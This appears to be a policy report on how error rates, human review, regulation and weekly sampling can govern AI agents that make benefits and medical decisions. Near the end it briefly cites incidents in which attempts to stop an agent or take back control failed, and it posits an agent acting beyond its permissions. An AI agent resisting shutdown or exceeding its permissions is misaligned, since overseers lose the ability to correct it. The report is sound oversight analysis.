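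IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a specialist. The FDA could reasonably accept this because many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient can repeat the test a year later. Fewer than 200 patients in the trial had the disease, so the system's true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2%, a range that includes values below the goal.

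Later systems did better. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 88%, and AEYE-DS, cleared in 2022, achieved about 93% and 91%. The FDA's rule for such software requires evidence of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own only when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit reported a sensitivity of 99%. This is a medical version of approve-only authority, with a stricter target because nobody rechecks the X-rays that the system clears.

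All of these systems make one judgement about an image. For agents that go on to prescribe, Utah's agreements are the closest thing to an official accuracy standard. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce gives the pass marks for Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives those for Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne creams to new patients. Nolla's "hard stops" are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must block a prescription or send the patient to a physician.

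| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician review before issue | First 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later monthly checks | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Required agreement with physicians | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
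| Hard stops missed | No figure in the agreement | No figure in the fact sheet | None |

Doctronic's agreement names physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests. If the state accepted the support of either physician, the rate would be 97%, which would pass Nolla's test but still fail Legion's. A pass mark therefore needs a definition of agreement as well as a minimum rate.

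Legion's pass marks are also less demanding than they look. To exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, its AI can disagree on at most four. With four disagreements, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%. An AI with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. An AI with a true rate of 1.5%, which meets the standard, would fail about a third of the time.

Nolla's demand for no missed hard stops is a sensible use of the no-errors standard, but 100 patients are too few to test it well. If ten of them have a condition that should block the prescription, the AI could catch all ten and still plausibly have a miss rate of up to 26%. The state plans to have independent auditors stress-test the companies' safeguards, and they could check for missed hard stops far more efficiently by inventing patients who should all trigger one. If the AI missed none of 300 invented patients,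 that would put its miss rate below about 1%, at least for real patients who describe their conditions as clearly as the invented ones do.

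## Does human review catch an agent's errors, and what oversight is required?

No affordable test can rule out every serious error before an agent starts work, so public offices usually promise that a person will check what it does. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about an eighth to more than half of an AI system's mistakes. Most of these experiments concern AI that gives advice, and an agent that acts is probably harder to check. The European Union, the United States and Canada all have rules on human oversight, but none sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

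### How often reviewers correct wrong advice

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clear demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

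| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect might be smaller in a hospital, because a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust.

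Incorrect AI advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this effect in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose decisions improved greatly when the advice was correct.

Reviewers also reject correct advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies with help from a model that was 90% accurate. Their own judgments were only 76% accurate, so they would have done better to accept all of the model's answers.

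The evidence from government is less alarming, but narrower. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. But the civil servants could have deferred too much to both, so the result doesn't show that they would catch an algorithm's mistakes.

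In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

### A review that worked

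The most encouraging experiment tested human review of debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff then check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each requirement and shows the reviewer the passage it relied on. They had 66 law students review cases, some with the assistant and some without.

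Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements they would probably have judged correctly alone. Some gains rest on few cases. When a defect should have blocked the judgment, students rejected the case 82% of the time with the assistant and 73% without it, but only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect.

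The court itself granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Its staff have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten minutes, a checklist and 80 minutes of training. Much of the improvement over the court therefore came from better working conditions rather than AI.

Reviewers seem to do best when they can look up the right answer, as when a law student checks a case file for the date of the last payment. A person judging whether a stranger is lying has nothing to look up, and a radiologist has only the same difficult image. Checking an agent's claim about a payslip is more like the law student's task, if the reviewer has the payslip.

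### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

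Agencies can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve everything. Discretion to override the system doesn't help much if officials use it badly. Green cites evidence that police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were, and that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. None of the policies that call for meaningful review define it. A right to request human review afterwards depends on the injured person requesting it, and many people don't know how.

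Green also argues that weak review makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agency and its supplier shift blame to the reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed this evidence and approved the plan.

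Green acknowledges contrary evidence from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of Green's other evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The Los Angeles results suggest that review can work better when the answer is in the file. But they also support Green's main demand, because the court's ordinary review let every defective case in the sample through, and nobody would have known without an audit.

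### What review removes and what it costs

If an agent gets 2% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 1% remain. This assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. In general,

remaining error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w,

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and w is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. If reviewers wrongly change just 1% of correct decisions, the remaining error rate is

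0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2%,

and the review has achieved nothing. The more accurate the agent is, the more careful reviewers must be, because they see far more correct decisions than wrong ones. Review can still be worthwhile at an unchanged error rate if it replaces false denials with less harmful errors, such as short delays.

Reviewing every decision also takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes each, 10,000 decisions a day take 500 hours to review, or about 67 people working seven and a half hours without breaks. If the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch half of those 200 errors, each correction takes five hours of staff time. If the error rate falls to 0.2% and reviewers still catch half, each correction takes 50 hours.

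An office can use that time better by concentrating on the decisions that could hurt people most. If 500 of the 10,000 decisions would stop or refuse a payment, eleven people could spend ten minutes on each, more than three times as long as before. The office would then rely on random checks for the other 9,500.

Sometimes an agency can afford to review every case properly. Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year, and reviewing them at four minutes each takes about 2,000 hours. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed 14.1 minutes per case to check the requirements thoroughly. Spending that long on every case would take about 5,000 more hours a year, or roughly three extra staff.

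A third option is to let another AI system choose which decisions people check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food assistance. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those, which removes 64% of detectable errors. Even if the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases would bring just 21 jurisdictions to the study's accuracy target, compared with 27 if staff also did ordinary reviews. These results depend on assumed rates rather than measured ones, but in any such system some kinds of error never produce a flag, so people have to check unflagged cases to find them.

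### The conditions for useful review

Reviewers need enough time to open the evidence, as the Los Angeles court shows. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complicated tasks may have made people rely too much on a computer's advice. An office can test whether its reviewers have enough time by giving a few of them twice as long and comparing how many errors they find.

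Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. If an official sees only the agent's summary and the tax figure it used, she can't discover that the office cleaner's hours have fallen. She would have to see the cleaner's report of the change or phone the cleaner. Asking the agent for its reasons is no substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Worledge and colleagues' assistant instead copied its quotations from the court file, and students could open the original page. This helps a reviewer notice that the AI has misread a document, but not that the document is out of date.

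Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can help reviewers keep their judgment independent. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI assistance for specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The assistance worked best when specialists used it to check scoring they had already done. Some still accepted the AI's false detections, so deciding first doesn't fully protect their independence.

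Reviewers must have the authority to overrule the agent, and overruling it should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If an official has to write a paragraph to reject a suspension but only click to approve one, she will approve more suspensions, particularly near the end of the day. Having to answer for their decisions can also help people resist automation bias.

The office also has to explain to reviewers what their job is. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people assigned to oversee an AI system that graded tests mostly began by regrading the tests themselves. They later suggested focusing on unusual answers and on cases where a few missing points would make a student fail. A benefits reviewer could likewise start with claimants who have irregular earnings or who would lose their whole payment.

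Reviewers also need to see errors often enough to stay attentive, so they can get worse at catching errors as an agent improves. At a 2% error rate, an official who checks 150 decisions a day sees about three errors. At 0.1%, she sees one about every seven working days. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

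Airport security systems keep staff alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images they inspect. A benefits office could add invented files with known errors to its reviewers' lists, as long as it kept those files out of the payment system. This would keep reviewers alert and show the office what share of errors they catch, which agencies rarely know.

### Reviewing an agent that acts

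*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common forms of oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall results. According to the book, these models were designed for a classifier, which produces an output for someone to use. An agent may have searched records, written letters and changed a file before anyone checks its work.

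*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments that a team of AI agents ran under human supervision. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents often found faults by examining code and logs, and they also corrected some of the human's mistakes. The human was better at noticing when results didn't make physical sense, for example when measurements stayed on a grid five times coarser than the agents' settings allowed.

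Three experiments in one laboratory can't establish a typical catch rate, but a benefits office could divide the work similarly. Software could check whether every record was recent and whether the agent opened the files it cited. An official could judge whether a cleaner's earnings plausibly doubled while her employer was cutting hours. A second agent can also help, but it may miss the same errors if it runs on the same model.

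Approval also has to come before the action that causes harm. If an official approves only the final letter, the agent may already have copied a wrong earnings figure to the housing department.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who can receive essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. An agent that suspends rent support would qualify. The main duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, delayed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date can apply to AI that counts as a medical device.

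Systems that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. The original act gave their providers and deployers until 2 August 2030, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the omnibus, still shows a milestone that month. An office that buys an agent before December 2027 could run it for more than two years before the duties apply, unless the agent's design changes significantly. Data protection law, including its restriction on automated decisions, applies in the meantime.

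The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must choose measures and thresholds in advance, test the system against them, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These requirements don't set an acceptable error rate, but the stated accuracy gives an agency a figure to question and write into a contract.

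The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The people overseeing it must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, and this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision either. It specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

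A deployer, such as a benefits agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator.

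*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act, explains that public authorities must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the omnibus lets an authority refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material. This resembles the written justification Green wants, except that the authority doesn't need the public's approval.

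An agency can also become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose agent to decide benefit claims, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, including testing. The original supplier must normally help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency should check for this restriction before it builds anything.

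### American and Canadian rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, as many decisions about benefits and health care do. By April 2026, agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, but its chief AI officer can waive some of them.

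The memorandum requires suitable human oversight but sets no acceptable error rate or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It applies to federal agencies, so it doesn't directly control a state that uses an AI agent to process food assistance, even though the federal government pays for most of the benefits.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to a rule about when an agent may act alone. A federal department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with brief, easily reversed effects, and level IV covers those with irreversible effects. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the two higher levels, the version that Green quotes requires people to be involved at specific points and a human to make the final decision. The higher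 levels start at a score of about 50%, which measures the system's expected impact, not how often it is wrong.

Canada's directive sensibly links human involvement to reversibility, but an office could still comply with a final human decision that takes 20 seconds. The directive also covers only federal institutions, while the provinces run most health care and social assistance.

| | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum | Canadian directive |
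|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Providers and deployers | Federal agencies | Federal departments |
| Date for benefits systems | December 2027, later for some existing systems | April 2026 | Already in force |
| Maximum error rate | None | None | None |
| Minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch | None | None | None |
| Human approval of each decision | Not generally | Not generally | Yes, at the two higher levels |

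A single error rate would be hard to write into a law that covers both parking permits and chemotherapy. But if the law sets no rate, each agency can choose its own or avoid choosing. The pass marks in Utah's prescription agreements show that a regulator can set figures for a single task.

### Checking a sample every week

Once an agent is running, its error rate can rise because the rules change, a database goes out of date or the supplier updates the model. The most reliable way to notice an increase is to re-examine a random sample of finished cases every week. Staff should work out the right answer from the original evidence before they see what the agent did.

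Suppose an agent normally gets 2% of cases wrong. The office re-checks 200 a week, so it expects four errors, but chance alone will sometimes produce six or seven. It therefore decides to raise an alarm at nine or more. The probability of exactly k errors among n cases with an error rate of p is

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

An alarm triggered by nine or more errors would be false in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the alarm goes off in about 41% of weeks. The office would probably notice within a month, since the chance of at least one alarm in four weeks is 88%. But if the agent makes 50,000 decisions a week, the doubling causes 1,000 extra errors each week, and on average about 2,500 by the first alarm.

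Checking 800 cases a week, with an alarm at 25 errors, would keep the false alarm rate at about 2% and catch a doubling of the error rate in about nine weeks out of ten. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people. It would be justified for stopped payments but excessive for misspelt addresses.

These calculations assume that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and an alarm set at nine errors goes off in only about 2% of weeks. Lowering the alarm to six errors would still catch the doubling in only 21% of weeks, so it is better to do fewer re-checks carefully than to rush through many.

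The office also needs to sample high-risk groups separately. Suppose a tenth of claimants have irregular earnings and the agent's error rate for them jumps from 2% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 2.8%, and the original alarm goes off in about 11% of weeks. If the office instead took 100 of its 200 cases from this group, with a separate alarm at six errors, it would catch the jump in about 94% of weeks. It would then have to weight the results to calculate the overall rate. It would also have to choose the groups before looking at the results, because an office that compares dozens of groups will find differences by chance.

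Incident reports from staff, claimants, landlords and advice charities can reveal problems that a small sample misses. An error that affects one case in 10,000 would appear in a weekly sample of 200 about once a year, but a single report could lead the office to every similar case. Reports can't measure the error rate, since people report only what they notice.

### Why counting appeals isn't enough

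A low number of appeals is weak evidence that an office's decisions are good, though offices often treat it as a sign that they are. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases, yet Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of the judgments they audited had a defect that should have blocked them and another 10% should have been for a smaller sum. Appeals also arrive months after the decision, and almost nobody appeals against an award that should not have been made.

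AI is now making the number of appeals harder to interpret. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at a British consultancy, describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band was fair. The agent found that his band was higher than his neighbours' and offered to continue. He estimates that a complete appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12 pence. According to the article, benefit appeals to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, which could also reflect more claims or worse decisions.

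Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, and the tribunal decides every appeal correctly. AI tools then make appealing much easier.

| | Before AI tools | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 20% of 500 = 100 | 50% of 500 = 250 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 5% of 9,500 = 475 | 20% of 9,500 = 1,900 |
| Total appeals | 575 | 2,150 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 17% | 12% |

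The agent's error rate hasn't changed, but the number of appeals nearly quadruples, which makes the agent look much worse, and a smaller share of them succeed, which makes it look better.

In this example, AI-written appeals still help 150 more people get the money they are owed. Difficult forms may be the only reason some of them didn't appeal before. But the tribunal has almost four times as many cases to hear, so everyone may wait longer unless it gets more staff. An AI tool may also add false details to an appeal, and officials can no longer tell much about the strength of a case from how polished the writing is.

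The content of appeals is more useful than their number. If three claimants show that the agent used last quarter's earnings, the office should search for every case with the same error, including those of people who never appealed.

### When to stop the agent

An office should decide before launch which results will make it restrict or stop the agent. After launch, it will have spent money and made promises, and it will be easy to find reasons to wait for more data. Santoro's proposed limits also include thresholds for shutting a system down.

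The response can depend on how serious the evidence is. A benefits office might use rules like these:

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 | Officials approve every suspension while staff re-check 400 more cases |
| Six or more errors among 100 people in a high-risk group | Officials take over that group's claims |
| The agent takes an action it has no permission to take | The office stops the agent at once |

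The second sample in the first row guards against overreacting to chance. If the office treats 13 or more errors in the 400 cases as confirmation, it will wrongly confirm a problem about 6% of the time when the error rate is still 2%, and correctly confirm one about 81% of the time when the rate has doubled to 4%. While the office checks the second sample, the agent can no longer stop payments alone, which protects claimants.

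Stopping an agent must also leave people safe. For a benefits agent, that usually means existing payments continue and unfinished claims go to officials. The office should rehearse the shutdown and handover, since Wang and colleagues found dozens of incidents in which an attempt to stop an agent or hand over control failed. It also needs enough trained officials to do the work while the agent is off. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers may have to keep running an agent it knows is making mistakes.
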